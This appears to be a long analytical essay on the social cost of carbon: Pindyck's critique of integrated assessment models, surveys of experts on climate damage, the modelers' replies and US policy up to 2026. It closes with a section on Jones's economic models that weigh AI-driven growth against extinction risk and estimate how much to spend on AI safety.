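Pindyck's own critique also casts doubt on this method. If economists know almost nothing about the damage from extreme warming, collecting hundreds of opinions does not create the missing knowledge. Pindyck replies that IAM equations already express expert opinion, that of the modeler, and that a complex model "throws a curtain over our lack of knowledge". A survey shows how much experts disagree, which is a good reason to publish the full spread of answers but gives less support to their average. One clear benefit of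 the method's simplicity is that a reader with a calculator can find the problems described above.

### What other surveys have found

Researchers had surveyed experts on climate damage long before Pindyck did. For *Expert opinion on climate change* (1994), Nordhaus interviewed 19 social and natural scientists. Their estimates covered an enormous range, with a large gap between mainstream economists and natural scientists. Pindyck's survey shows a gap in the same direction more than 20 years later.

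*The Wisdom of the Economic Crowd* (Howard and Sylvan 2016) repeated some of Nordhaus's questions with a much larger group. Howard and Sylvan invited 1,103 researchers who had published articles related to climate change in leading economics and environmental economics journals, and 365 completed the survey. For *Gauging Economic Consensus on Climate Change* (2021), they invited 2,169 economists, and 738 took part. The table also includes a small survey that Schauer published in 1995.

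| Survey | Participants | Scenario | Mean loss of GDP | Median loss of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, 1994 | 19 | 3°C by 2090 | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| Schauer, 1995 | 14 | 2.5°C | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| Howard and Sylvan, 2016 | 365 | 3°C by 2090 | 10.2% | 5.5% |
| Howard and Sylvan, 2021 | 738 | 3°C by 2075 | 8.5% | 5% |

Expert estimates have risen since the 1990s, but the questions differed. According to Howard and Sylvan, Nordhaus asked only about market losses, whereas they asked respondents to include non-market losses too, so part of the increase may come from the wording.

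The mean is much higher than the median in every survey, because a minority of experts give very high figures. This is also true of the answers about catastrophe. In the 2016 paper, the mean probability that 3°C of warming would cause a lasting loss of at least 25 percent of income was 22 percent, close to the 26 percent for a somewhat smaller loss in Pindyck's survey. But the median was 10 percent. Among experts chosen for their articles in general economics journals, the mean was 11.3 percent and the median 5 percent.

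If each expert is equally likely to be right, the mean of the experts' answers is the correct probability for calculating an expected loss. The median is safer if the highest answers mostly reflect misunderstanding.

There is some evidence that experts misunderstood the 2021 survey. In February of that year, they estimated the loss in 2025, with warming of 1.2°C. Even without the most extreme 1 percent of answers, the highest estimate was 45 percent of GDP. With stricter trimming, the highest was still 18 percent, which Howard and Sylvan compared to a permanent Great Depression arriving in less than five years. They therefore trimmed further and relied mainly on medians. If some experts gave implausible answers about a date four years away, their answers about 2075 deserve caution too.

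The economists also estimated losses at temperatures for which the studies behind damage functions offer little evidence. The median loss was 10 percent for 5°C in 2130 and 20 percent for 7°C in 2220. If damage rose with the square of temperature, a 5 percent loss at 3°C would imply about 14 percent at 5°C and 27 percent at 7°C. So the economists expected damage to rise more slowly than in DICE at high temperatures, although they started from a higher level. They also expected faster warming to do more damage. The median loss from 3°C was 6 percent if the world reached it in 2050 and 4 percent if it took until 2100.

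Experts' estimates are generally higher than those in the published literature. In *A Survey of Global Impacts of Climate Change*, Nordhaus and Moffat combined existing studies and estimated a loss of about 2 percent of income at 3°C and 8 percent at 6°C, after raising their estimates by a quarter to cover damages that the studies leave out. Experts may be allowing for more of these omissions. They may also be reacting to the news. When Howard and Sylvan asked respondents what had most affected their views in recent years, the most common answer was extreme weather attributed to climate change, ahead of new research. Howard and Sylvan also report that in 2017 the US National Academies recommended expert elicitation for projecting emissions and economic growth but cautioned against using it to estimate climate damage.

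A more recent survey, *Recalibrating Climate Risk*, consulted only climate scientists. The University of Exeter and the think tank Carbon Tracker published it in 2026, drawing on the judgment of 68 scientists from 12 countries, according to Common Dreams. Carbon Tracker says the report warns that many damage models rely on global average temperature, while much of the harm comes from local heatwaves, floods and droughts. The report also criticizes GDP as a measure, since rebuilding after a disaster can raise GDP even though people are worse off. This criticism also applies to Pindyck's method, because he asks experts to express every kind of harm as a loss of GDP. The report advises modelers to give ranges instead of single best estimates. Its lead author, Jesse Abrams, said the scientists were "unambiguous" that current models underestimate damage, according to the University of Exeter.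 Their agreement is less surprising given that the group included no economists, whose answers differed from those of climate scientists in earlier surveys.

Howard and Sylvan agree with Pindyck that official estimates depend too much on the opinions of a few modelers, but they would keep the IAMs and use surveys to set the most uncertain inputs. They think that abandoning the models "throws the baby out with the bath water." Without a model, economists would have to work through the whole chain from emissions to lost welfare themselves. When Howard and Sylvan put their respondents' damage estimates and discount rates into the 2013 version of DICE, the SCC rose more than tenfold in most cases.

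## Whether a flawed model is better than none

Howard and Sylvan's advice to repair the models and keep using them is the usual reply to Pindyck, and he addressed it in his 2015 paper. Defenders of IAMs had told him that every model simplifies, that climate change is too complicated to think about without one, and that experts who give an opinion already have a model in their heads and might as well write it down. Pindyck answered that an imperfect model might be better than none if its users were honest about its limits, but that often they are not.

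### The argument from scientific honesty

Pindyck does not want economists to stop building IAMs. He calls the early ones teaching devices, which helped economists understand how greenhouse gases build up, how they might raise temperatures, and how warming might reduce consumption. Nordhaus used DICE this way in a 2013 book for students and general readers. An economist can use such a model to tell a logically coherent story even if nobody should rely on its numbers. Pindyck objects when a government uses those numbers to set a tax or judge a regulation.

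A large IAM has many equations, sometimes poorly documented, so a reader can hardly assess each one, let alone work out how they interact. The user enters assumptions about emissions and discount rates and gets a dollar figure. Pindyck argues that the figure acquires "a veneer of scientific legitimacy" because a computer produced it, which it would lack if an economist simply stated it as an opinion. He compares this to the "technical analysis" of stock prices, in which analysts use terms like "resistance levels" to make guesses about the market sound scientific.

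His main comparison is with the *Limits to Growth* controversy of the 1970s. Jay Forrester, and a team that included Donella and Dennis Meadows, built computer models of the world economy that predicted collapse. Pindyck reduces their argument to five claims:

1. The earth contains finite amounts of oil, copper and other nonrenewable resources.
2. Much of the economy depends on these resources.
3. They will run out, probably very soon.
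4. Living standards will then fall dramatically.
5. Society should therefore cut its use of resources now and slow population growth.

Pindyck accepts the first two claims but says the others ignore basic economics. As copper becomes scarcer, its price rises, so people use less of it and look for substitutes. The real prices of most resources had fallen over the 40 years before he wrote. Nordhaus, one of the economists who criticized the models, showed that they were essentially the five claims with growth rates attached. Pindyck thinks the public trusted the models anyway, partly because solving them required a computer.

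The comparison shows that a computer model can make a weak argument look strong, but it fits IAMs imperfectly. Forrester and the Meadows team left out how prices respond to scarcity, which economists already knew, whereas IAM developers are missing knowledge that nobody has. Pindyck says he does not equate the two, since IAM developers try to follow climate science and economics as far as they can. The episode also helps his opponents a little, because Nordhaus could refute the *Limits to Growth* models only by examining their equations. If Forrester had merely announced that the world was running out of resources, critics would have had less to examine.

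Whether policy makers are misled is a question of fact, and Pindyck offers analogies more than evidence. The record is mixed. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the benefits of its Clean Power Plan for power plants in 2014, its summary gave results for all four official SCC values, so readers could see how much they differed. That same year, a Senate bill proposed a carbon fee starting at $42 a ton. According to Metcalf and Stock, the press release said the fee followed the government's central estimate, which it described as "the value of the harms caused by carbon pollution", without mentioning the range.

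### Flexibility, choice of model and catastrophe

Setting honesty aside, Pindyck sees three further problems with relying on IAMs.

One of Pindyck's objections is that modelers have too much freedom. He writes that by changing the discount rate alone, a modeler can probably make any of the three official models produce a social cost of carbon of a few dollars, several hundred dollars, or anything in between. Someone who already favors a strict or lax policy can therefore find a number to support it. The Interagency Working Group limited this freedom by giving all three models the same discount rates, but this meant that officials chose the rates instead of modelers.

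Pindyck argues that once an agency fixes the discount rate, the choice of model hardly matters, and he calls the model "almost a distraction." Nordhaus used DICE and estimated the social cost of carbon at $11 a ton, while Stern's results, using PAGE, were consistent with more than $200. Pindyck attributes the gap mainly to the discount rate. Society pays for emission cuts now and receives most of the benefit decades later, so the rate largely determines what the benefit is worth today.

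The official results do not support the claim that the choice of model matters little. At a 3 percent discount rate, the Interagency Working Group's average SCC estimates in 2010 were $6 for FUND and $30 for PAGE, a fivefold difference with the same inputs. Within DICE, lowering the discount rate from 5 percent to 2.5 percent raised the SCC from $9 to $42, a little less than fivefold. Pindyck's own example changes the model and the discount rate at once, so it cannot separate their effects. Finding that one discount rate leads to $11 and another to $200 also requires a model.

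But this correction does not make the official figure more reliable. If FUND's and PAGE's estimates differ fivefold even with the same discount rate, an estimate of the social cost of carbon also depends on which view of climate damage the user adopts.

The last problem is estimating catastrophes. Pindyck argues that unless the discount rate is very low, the most likely climate scenarios do too little damage to justify a high SCC, so the estimate depends mostly on unlikely scenarios that IAMs cannot assess. His claim about the likely scenarios has weakened since 2015. Rennert and colleagues got an SCC of $80 at a 3 percent discount rate by adding up damage in just four sectors, compared with the official $33 that Pindyck quotes for the same rate. Metcalf and Stock also warn against considering only catastrophes. They argue that ordinary warming is likely to disrupt vulnerable communities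 within a few decades, and that ignoring this would damage the United States' credibility in negotiations with developing countries.

### The modelers' replies

Weyant (2014), replying to Pindyck in *Integrated assessment of climate change*, agreed that the weaknesses Pindyck had identified deserve careful study, but thought that calling the models useless "fundamentally misconceives the enterprise." No one can solve all the equations of a climate and an economy in their head. A model lets an analyst work out what follows from a set of assumptions, then change one and see what happens. Weyant wrote that the uncertainties are inherent in climate change and "not manufactured by the models."

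That is true, but Pindyck's complaint is that the models hide uncertainty, not that they create it. Weyant partly addresses this complaint. He wants modelers to make their calculations more transparent and to consider a full set of assumptions, and he describes the results as a good place to start thinking about climate policy but "a poor place to finish". He also reports that, even with similar inputs, PAGE gives results about four times as high as DICE's, and FUND gives results about a quarter of DICE's.

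Weyant's other main reply is that Pindyck's criticism covers only some IAMs. In *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change* (Weyant 2017), he distinguishes two types:

- **Detailed-process IAMs** describe energy systems, land use and climate impacts in some detail. They may stop at physical results, such as lost crops or flooded land, without adding everything up in dollars. Analysts often use them to find the cheapest way to meet a given climate target.
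- **Benefit-cost IAMs**, such as DICE, PAGE and FUND, are much simpler. They combine all damages into a single economic measure and can calculate the emissions path that maximizes welfare.

Pindyck's criticism of damage functions does not apply to studies of the cheapest way to meet a target, because they do not use damage functions. This is a good defense of much of the field, but not of the SCC, which requires a dollar value for damage. SCC estimates also come from a small group of models. Weyant cites a review that found 27 studies with independent estimates published between 1980 and 2012. Of these, 19 used some version of DICE, PAGE or FUND, and most of the other eight simplified or extended one of the three.

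According to Weyant, Nordhaus accepted many of Pindyck's individual criticisms in *Estimates of the Social Cost of Carbon* (2014) but still considered the models useful. In his 2017 overview, Nordhaus explains that IAMs keep projections consistent with one another, such as those for GDP and emissions. He adds that they trace a policy's effects through the economy and the climate and show which uncertainties matter most. He also credits them with turning economists and environmentalists away from an engineering approach, in which officials prescribe what to do, and toward carbon taxes and tradable permits.

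Pindyck complains that modelers make up their parameter values. Nordhaus answers that IAMs rely on calibration, in which the modeler sets values from outside evidence instead of estimating the whole system statistically. Climate models and many engineering models are calibrated too, because they are too complex to estimate or the necessary data do not exist. Outside evidence can lead to values that few modelers would have guessed. For example, Nordhaus's research on American hurricanes suggested that damage rises with the ninth power of maximum wind speed, so winds 10 percent faster do about 2.4 times as much damage. But hurricanes are, in his words, "only a small slice of damage", and calibrated values are unreliable when the evidence behind them is weak.

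Nordhaus acknowledges that standard statistical tests cannot be applied to IAMs, that damage functions have been the hardest part to build, and that most damage studies stop at about 3°C of warming. He also compared successive versions of DICE over 25 years and found that revisions to the environmental parts had been fairly small, while those to output, damages and the SCC had been particularly large. This fits Pindyck's view that the economics is shakier than the climate science. The revisions also show that modelers change their numbers as evidence arrives, which Weyant counts among the advantages of having a model.

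The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Pindyck concludes in the published version of his 2015 paper that the best one can do for now is "a simple sensitivity analysis on key parameters" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models*, 2018). A sensitivity analysis requires a model, because it changes one input at a time and records how the result responds, and it is close to what Weyant recommends. The two sides still disagree about whether a government should use a single figure from such a model in its regulations.

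### Five alternatives to the official method

Metcalf and Stock approach this from the regulator's side. An agency that weighs costs against benefits needs a number for the benefit of cutting emissions, along with some measure of how uncertain it is. They propose five criteria for choosing a method:

- It should use the best available science and quantify the uncertainty.
- Other people should be able to understand and reproduce it.
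- Outside experts should review it, and the government should update it regularly.
- It should show researchers where better evidence would help most.
- Courts should not find it arbitrary, and it should be as free as possible from political influence.

They then consider five alternatives to the Interagency Working Group's approach:

| Alternative | Advantage | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Use no SCC until research improves | Avoids highly uncertain figures | Treats the damage as zero, which is clearly wrong |
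| Let each agency choose its own SCC | Gives courts the value they demand | Duplicates work and is hard to explain |
| Use carbon prices that exist elsewhere | Easy to explain and update | Prices reflect political bargaining as well as damage |
| Build an official government IAM | Keeps expertise inside government | Officials would make many judgments open to political pressure |
| Ask a panel of experts | Could reflect current science and its uncertainty | Hard to reproduce, and politics could influence who sits on it |

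The United States had already let agencies choose their own estimates. In 2008 the EPA and the fuel-economy agency both used Richard Tol's survey of published estimates. The fuel-economy agency averaged 125 of them and got $33 a ton. The EPA used only studies completed since 1995 and grouped them by discount rate, which gave $40 at 3 percent and $68 at 2 percent. When it counted only damage to the United States, the figures fell to $1 and $4. Officials can therefore reach very different numbers without running a model, by choosing which published results to use and whose losses to count.

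Metcalf and Stock are especially critical of the expert panel they attribute to Pindyck. They imagine a standing group that meets every five years, and they think Pindyck would forbid its members to use IAMs. They argue that this rule would exclude people who have spent their careers building these models. The panel's reasoning would be hard to follow or reproduce, and a court would probably find it arbitrary to ban a whole class of scientific tools. Organizers also tend to balance panels by viewpoint instead of scientific credibility, which invites political influence.

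Pindyck did not propose banning IAMs, although the objection to a ban is sound. In the 2015 paper he wrote that some experts might base their opinions on one or more IAMs and that this was fine. Without a ban to object to, Metcalf and Stock have a weaker case. They concede that a well-run panel could use the best available science, update its figure regularly, convey the uncertainty and guide researchers. Their remaining objections are that a panel's judgment is hard to reproduce and that its members might be chosen for political reasons. Pindyck would add that political selection is also a risk with the official method, because the equations in an IAM already express an expert's opinion and somebody has to choose which modelers to rely on.

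Metcalf and Stock find that the interagency process meets their criteria reasonably well, but they criticize it for having no fixed schedule for updates and no formal outside review. They are also uneasy that the Executive Office of the President organized it. They recommend thinking of the SCC as a process that keeps producing better estimates, with the National Academies reviewing the work at regular intervals.

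### Rebuilding the estimate in modules

The government had asked the National Academies for advice in 2015. Their report, *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017), recommended replacing the three complete models with a single framework of four modules. The first projects population, GDP and emissions, the second turns emissions into temperature and sea-level rise, the third turns those changes into dollar losses, and the fourth discounts the losses. Specialists in each field can build and test their own module, and the government can replace one without rebuilding the rest. The committee also advised linking the discount rate to economic growth and updating the estimate about every five years.

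The modular design addresses Pindyck's complaint about black boxes better than the earlier method did. A critic who doubts the damage estimates can replace that module and see how much the social cost of carbon changes, as Rennert and colleagues did with GIVE. Replacing a module does not establish which damage function holds at 6°C or how much weight future generations deserve.

In 2023 the EPA adopted a modular approach that drew on newer damage research. Its central estimate of the social cost of carbon (SCC) was $190 a ton, several times the earlier official figures. Part of the increase came from better evidence, and part came from the EPA's choice of a discount rate of about 2 percent for that estimate. In the GIVE model, lowering the rate from 3 to 2 percent was enough to raise the SCC from $80 to $185. A modular approach makes the choice of discount rate easier to see but doesn't remove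 the need to choose one.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), some members of Congress doubted that the method behind the new estimates followed federal guidance, while others had worried that the earlier estimates were out of date and too low.

### From "certainly not zero" to no official value

American policy offers an example of what happens when a government refuses to put a value on carbon damage. In 2006, before Pindyck's critique, the fuel-economy agency left the value out, arguing that it was too uncertain to estimate. An appeals court ruled in 2008 that the value was "certainly not zero" and called the omission "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision without a reasoned basis.

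In a similar case in 2014, the Bureau of Land Management had approved an expansion of coal mining in a Colorado national forest. It had valued the lease's benefits but not the damage from the greenhouse gases, saying that no standard method existed. A federal judge disagreed, pointed to the official SCC and set the lease decision aside. Both rulings concern an agency that valued only one side of a cost-benefit comparison.

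President Trump's executive order of January 20, 2025, disbanded the Interagency Working Group and withdrew its estimates. The stated grounds were that the SCC had "logical deficiencies, a poor basis in empirical science, politicization", and no foundation in legislation. On May 5, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only as far as the law plainly requires (Clark 2025, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*). He said that even agencies that must count tons of emissions should not put a dollar value on them, because the uncertainties are "too great". Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* that the guidance revoked the $190 figure.

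Clark cited uncertainty but did not mention Pindyck, though some of his reasoning is similar. He wrote that dollar estimates would "mislead the American public", and his list of eight uncertainties includes the discount rate and the economic effects of climate change. But the differences are larger. Clark's first item is whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, which Pindyck does not doubt. Clark's list also omits the possibility of a climate catastrophe, which Pindyck considers the most important uncertainty and a reason to cut emissions sooner.

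Other opponents of carbon policy had used Pindyck's work openly. In 2015 the Institute for Energy Research quoted his paper at length. It acknowledged that he supports government action on climate change, but concluded that the case for aggressive intervention was getting "weaker and weaker". The Heritage Foundation's *Social Cost of Carbon* makes the related argument, based on its own model runs, that reasonable changes in assumptions lower the SCC substantially, so the estimates are open to manipulation and should not guide regulation. *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon*, a reply from the research institute Resources for the Future, had objected to this use of Pindyck early on. It pointed out that he comes close to endorsing a carbon tax at the official SCC, and that problems with the models "don't justify inaction, as he himself argues."

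Nothing in Clark's instructions suggests that Pindyck's critique caused the withdrawal, and the EPA gave other reasons for its own review. Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, said in the EPA's announcement that the previous administration had used the SCC to advance its climate agenda at great cost. Michael Greenstone, who had helped create the official SCC, told the journalist Lisa Friedman that "feelings, not facts" would now guide federal policy. An opinion article in The Hill answered that every projection is uncertain and that SCC models include an explicit analysis of their uncertainty. Pindyck would accept only the first point, because he thinks the models' probability distributions are themselves guesses.

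Uncertainty about a benefit can be a reason to act cautiously, but it does not make the benefit zero. Metcalf and Stock discuss a similar question in monetary policy. William Brainard showed in 1967 that a central bank unsure of its model may do best to respond cautiously. Marc Giannoni later found that under different assumptions the bank should respond more strongly, to guard against the worst case. Neither result is a reason to shrink the estimate of the benefit.

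When an agency adds up costs and benefits, leaving out the dollar value has much the same effect as setting it to zero. Climate rules must then be justified by their other benefits alone, such as cleaner air. It is unclear how many rules would fail as a result, because Metcalf and Stock wrote in 2017 that they knew of no major regulation in which the SCC had been the deciding factor. Agencies could in principle report emissions in tons and let officials weigh them separately, but Clark told agencies to keep any such analysis to the legal minimum. An effective value of zero is also further than the IAM figures were from the $80 to $200 a ton that Pindyck drew from his survey.

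Clark anticipated legal trouble and wrote that he knew of no Supreme Court decision requiring agencies to put a value on emissions. If an appeals court has required it, he wrote, the agency should consult the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence", in which the government declines to follow a lower court's interpretation in other cases. Where the law does require a dollar value, he said agencies should follow the 2003 guidance on discount rates and normally count only damage within the United States. In the EPA's 2008 figures, counting only domestic damage reduced the value from $40 to $1.

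By late 2026 the dispute had moved from the value of emission cuts to whether the government may require them. Earlier that year the EPA had repealed its 2009 endangerment finding, which determined that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. Hankins, Doniger and Levin (2026) report in *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet* that in September the agency repealed the 2024 carbon standards for power plants and proposed to find that it has no authority to regulate their climate pollution. They work for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that has sued to stop the repeal. The agency now argues that power plant emissions do not contribute to dangerous air pollution, according to Gross (2026) in *Trump Doubles Down on Climate Denial*. CBS News' *EPA to eliminate limits on climate pollution from power plants* (2026) adds that the change could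 prevent future administrations from regulating these emissions. Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation* notes that the courts have yet to decide whether the EPA can withdraw from climate regulation altogether. If they allow it, there would be no such rules for a better SCC to support.

### Carbon values based on emission targets

A government can also drop the SCC and still put a high value on carbon. Britain has done so since 2009. Its analysts start from the country's emission targets and estimate the cost of the most expensive cut needed to meet them. Every department then uses that figure, so one doesn't pay £400 to avoid a ton while another turns down a cut that costs £200. A 2021 revision put the central value for 2020 at £241 a ton, with a range from about £120 to £361. France uses a similar method, and in 2019 a government commission recommended €250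 a ton for 2030.

This approach needs no damage function or estimate of the chance of catastrophe, but it still needs a model, usually a detailed-process one, to estimate the cost of meeting the target. That cost is also uncertain. Weyant notes that technology is difficult to forecast over 50 to 100 years, and that assumptions about which policies governments will choose can explain up to half of the spread in cost projections.

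The method also takes the target as given. In the 2016 version of DICE, the carbon price for 2020 was $35 a ton under the policy that maximizes welfare and $229 under a policy that keeps warming below 2.5°C. A government that adopts the higher price has decided that the limit is worth the extra cost. To defend that decision with a cost-benefit analysis, it would have to estimate the damage that the limit prevents. Nordhaus calculates that a damage function severe enough to justify a 2°C limit would imply an SCC of around $200.

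## Models that weigh AI-driven growth against extinction

Climate-economy models put a price on lost output, whereas economists who study advanced AI have to weigh a gain in output against possible human extinction. They have mostly used the same tools as climate economists: a utility function, a growth rate and a probability of disaster. Some of their models only show how the answer depends on the assumptions, while others calculate an acceptable level of risk or a share of GDP to spend on safety.

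### Jones's stopping rule

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the working-paper version of his 2024 article, starts with two equations. Using the AI for T years raises consumption per person from c₀ to

c = c₀e^(gT)

and humanity survives with probability

S = e^(−δT)

Here g is the growth rate with AI and δ is the extinction hazard. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once. Society chooses T and immediately either goes extinct or survives. If it survives, it consumes c every year from then on.

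Suppose that N people each get utility u(c) per year, and that death counts as zero. Expected welfare is then

e^(−δT) × N u(c) / ρ

One more year of AI adds a probability δ of losing everything, which costs δu(c) for each person in each future year. It also raises consumption by a fraction g. This is worth gcu′(c), where u′(c) is the value of an extra unit of consumption. Society should continue while the gain exceeds the cost, and stop at the level of consumption c* where they are equal:

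δu(c*) = gc*u′(c*)

Dividing both sides by δc*u′(c*) gives Jones's rule:

v(c*) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / [u′(c)c]

The left side, v, is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The right side is the growth AI adds divided by the hazard it creates. If AI adds 10 percent growth a year at a hazard of 1 percent, the ratio is 10, and society should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

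The rule does not depend on the population N or the discount rate ρ. The possible loss and the extra consumption affect the same number of people over the same endless future, so changing N or ρ changes both in the same proportion.

Jones sets v at 6 for the United States today. Estimates of what Americans will pay for safety imply that a life is worth around $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, about six times average consumption of $40,000. A year of life is worth more than a year's spending because the first dollars, which buy food and shelter, matter much more than the last ones.

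### From the rule to an acceptable risk

When η is 1 or more, v rises as people grow richer. They have more to lose and benefit less from extra money, so a gamble that made sense at first eventually stops being worthwhile. How soon this happens depends on η.

When η is 1, v = 6 + ln(c/c₀). For v to rise from 6 to 10, the logarithm must reach 4, so consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10 percent growth this takes 40 years. The chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent, so society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction.

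With η at 2, v = 7(c/c₀) − 1. So v reaches 10 when consumption has grown by only 57 percent, which takes four and a half years, and the total extinction risk over that time is about 4 percent.

The table gives the best stopping point for g = 10 percent. Jones reports the results for hazards of 1 and 2 percent, and the middle column follows from the same formula.

| | δ = 1% | δ = 1.5% | δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
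| η = 1 | 40 years, 55-fold growth, 33% risk | 6.7 years, 1.9-fold growth, 9.5% risk | Stop at once |
| η = 2 | 4.5 years, 1.6-fold growth, 4.4% risk | 0.9 years, 1.1-fold growth, 1.4% risk | Stop at once |
| η = 3 | 2.4 years, 1.3-fold growth, 2.4% risk | 0.5 years, 1.05-fold growth, 0.7% risk | Stop at once |

At a hazard of 2 percent, g/δ is 5. Since v is already 6, even the first year of AI is not worth the risk, whatever the value of η. Raising the hazard by half a percentage point therefore changes society's choice from using AI until income nearly doubles to never using it.

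A lower hazard can raise the total risk of extinction, because society then runs the AI for longer. With η at 1 and a hazard of 0.5 percent, society would run it for 140 years and accept a 50 percent chance of extinction. As the hazard approaches zero, the total risk approaches 63 percent. With η at 2, the total risk never exceeds about 5.5 percent.

Jones also points out that rich and poor people should disagree about AI. If η is 2, v is only 2.5 for someone who consumes half the American average. A gamble at a hazard of 2 percent is then worth taking for about five years for this person, but not at all for the average American.

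Jones describes the 1 and 2 percent hazards as illustrative and writes that they are "completely made up." He chose 10 percent growth to give AI's usefulness the benefit of the doubt. He says he aims "not to provide an exact answer" but to explain the economic forces involved. The model does this well. It shows why the curvature of utility matters so much, and a reader can check every step with a calculator.

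### A one-time risk and longer lives

Markus Academy (2023), summarizing a talk Jones gave in May 2023, compares AI with climate change as a fat-tailed risk and notes that the simple model "requires calibrating the existential risk." Jones's second model calculates the highest risk at which AI would still be worth adopting, so it does not need to assume a hazard. Readers can compare this cutoff with their own estimate of the danger.

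In this model, society decides once whether to adopt AI. If it does, there is some probability that everyone dies immediately. If people survive, either growth rises from 2 to 10 percent a year or consumption becomes infinite at once, which Jones calls a singularity. AI may also cut the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

The case of η = 2 shows how the calculation works. If today's consumption is 1 and v is 6, yearly utility is 7 − 1/c. It can never exceed 7, and people today already have 6. Jones sets time preference minus the birth rate at 1 percent and adds the death rate, which gives an effective discount rate of 2 percent. Total welfare is then 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g):

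- **No AI:** 350 − 25 = 325
- **AI with 10 percent growth:** 350 − 8.3 = 341.7
- **AI with infinite consumption:** 350
- **AI with 10 percent growth and half the death rate:** 466.7 − 8.7 = 458

If growth is AI's only benefit, adopting it raises welfare from 325 to 341.7. Society breaks even when the chance of survival is 325/341.7, or 95.1 percent, so it should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent. Infinite consumption raises this cutoff only to 7.1 percent, because people already have most of the utility that consumption can provide. Longer lives raise it to 29 percent.

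| Highest acceptable risk | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| η = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| η = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units." Extra years of life do not become less valuable the way extra cars do, so people can sensibly risk some years to gain others.

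The discount rate cancels out of the simple model but matters here, and its effect depends on how AI affects the death rate. Jones lowers time preference minus the birth rate from 1 percent to −0.45 percent, which gives the future much more weight. With η at 2 and infinite consumption, this lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI leaves the death rate unchanged. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk instead rises from 30 to 91 percent, because the many future generations would also live longer.

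The second model thus depends on a guess about medicine instead of the hazard. The halved death rate is an illustration rather than a forecast, and at η = 2 it multiplies the acceptable risk by six. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the cutoffs. Both models leave out the option of delaying AI until safety research has made it less dangerous.

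### How much to spend on safety

In his next paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones takes the development of AI as given and looks for the right amount to spend on making it safer. He begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP by reducing economic activity in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3 percent of those at risk. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous.

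The main argument relies on the value of a life. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 10 to 20 years, that is 5 to 10 percent of GDP a year. This amount is the most people would pay to remove the whole risk, so the right budget also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk.

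Jones's baseline makes these assumptions:

- Without any spending on safety, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and this risk arrives all at once after ten years.
- Half of the risk is impossible to remove.
- Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the rest, lowering the total risk from 1 to 0.75 percent.
- η is 2, and the welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

The best budget in this baseline is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, or 1.58 years' worth of GDP. Each year's worth halves the removable risk, so about a third of it remains, and the total risk falls from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time moves the budget considerably:

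| Change from the baseline | Share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2 percent | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% |

The budget falls to zero if spending is too ineffective or the risk is too small. According to Jones, a risk of 0.1 percent would be small enough.

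Because nobody knows the correct inputs, Jones ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 10 million draws, picking each input uniformly from a range. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share of it from 0 to 100 percent, and the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate from 0 to 99 percent. The value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger arrives from 5 to 20 years. The average budget was 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. When Jones raised the upper limit of the initial risk to 10 percent, the average budget rose to 20.7 percent of GDP. As with the climate simulations, the results depend on ranges that the modeler chose.

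Jones concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most cases. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts this at more than $310 billion for the United States. Jones told Gilson that he could not name the exact figure, but "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now." In slides for an August 2025 talk, Jones made the more modest claim that $100 billion, or a third of 1 percent of GDP, is straightforward to justify.

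In the March 2025 draft, however, the baseline budget is hard to reconcile with the assumed value of life. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. This lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is worth $10 million, so the cost is about four times the benefit. The discrepancy appears to arise because the model measures spending in units of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of consumption.

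Correcting the units reduces the optimal budget in the baseline case to zero, because even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of risk reduction. Spending the first 1 percent of one year's GDP would cost each person $850 and lower the risk by about 0.0035 percentage points, which is worth about $350. With the other assumptions unchanged, some spending becomes worthwhile only when the initial risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. At 5 percent, the lower of the median answers in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the corrected formula gives a budget of about 8 percent of GDP a year.

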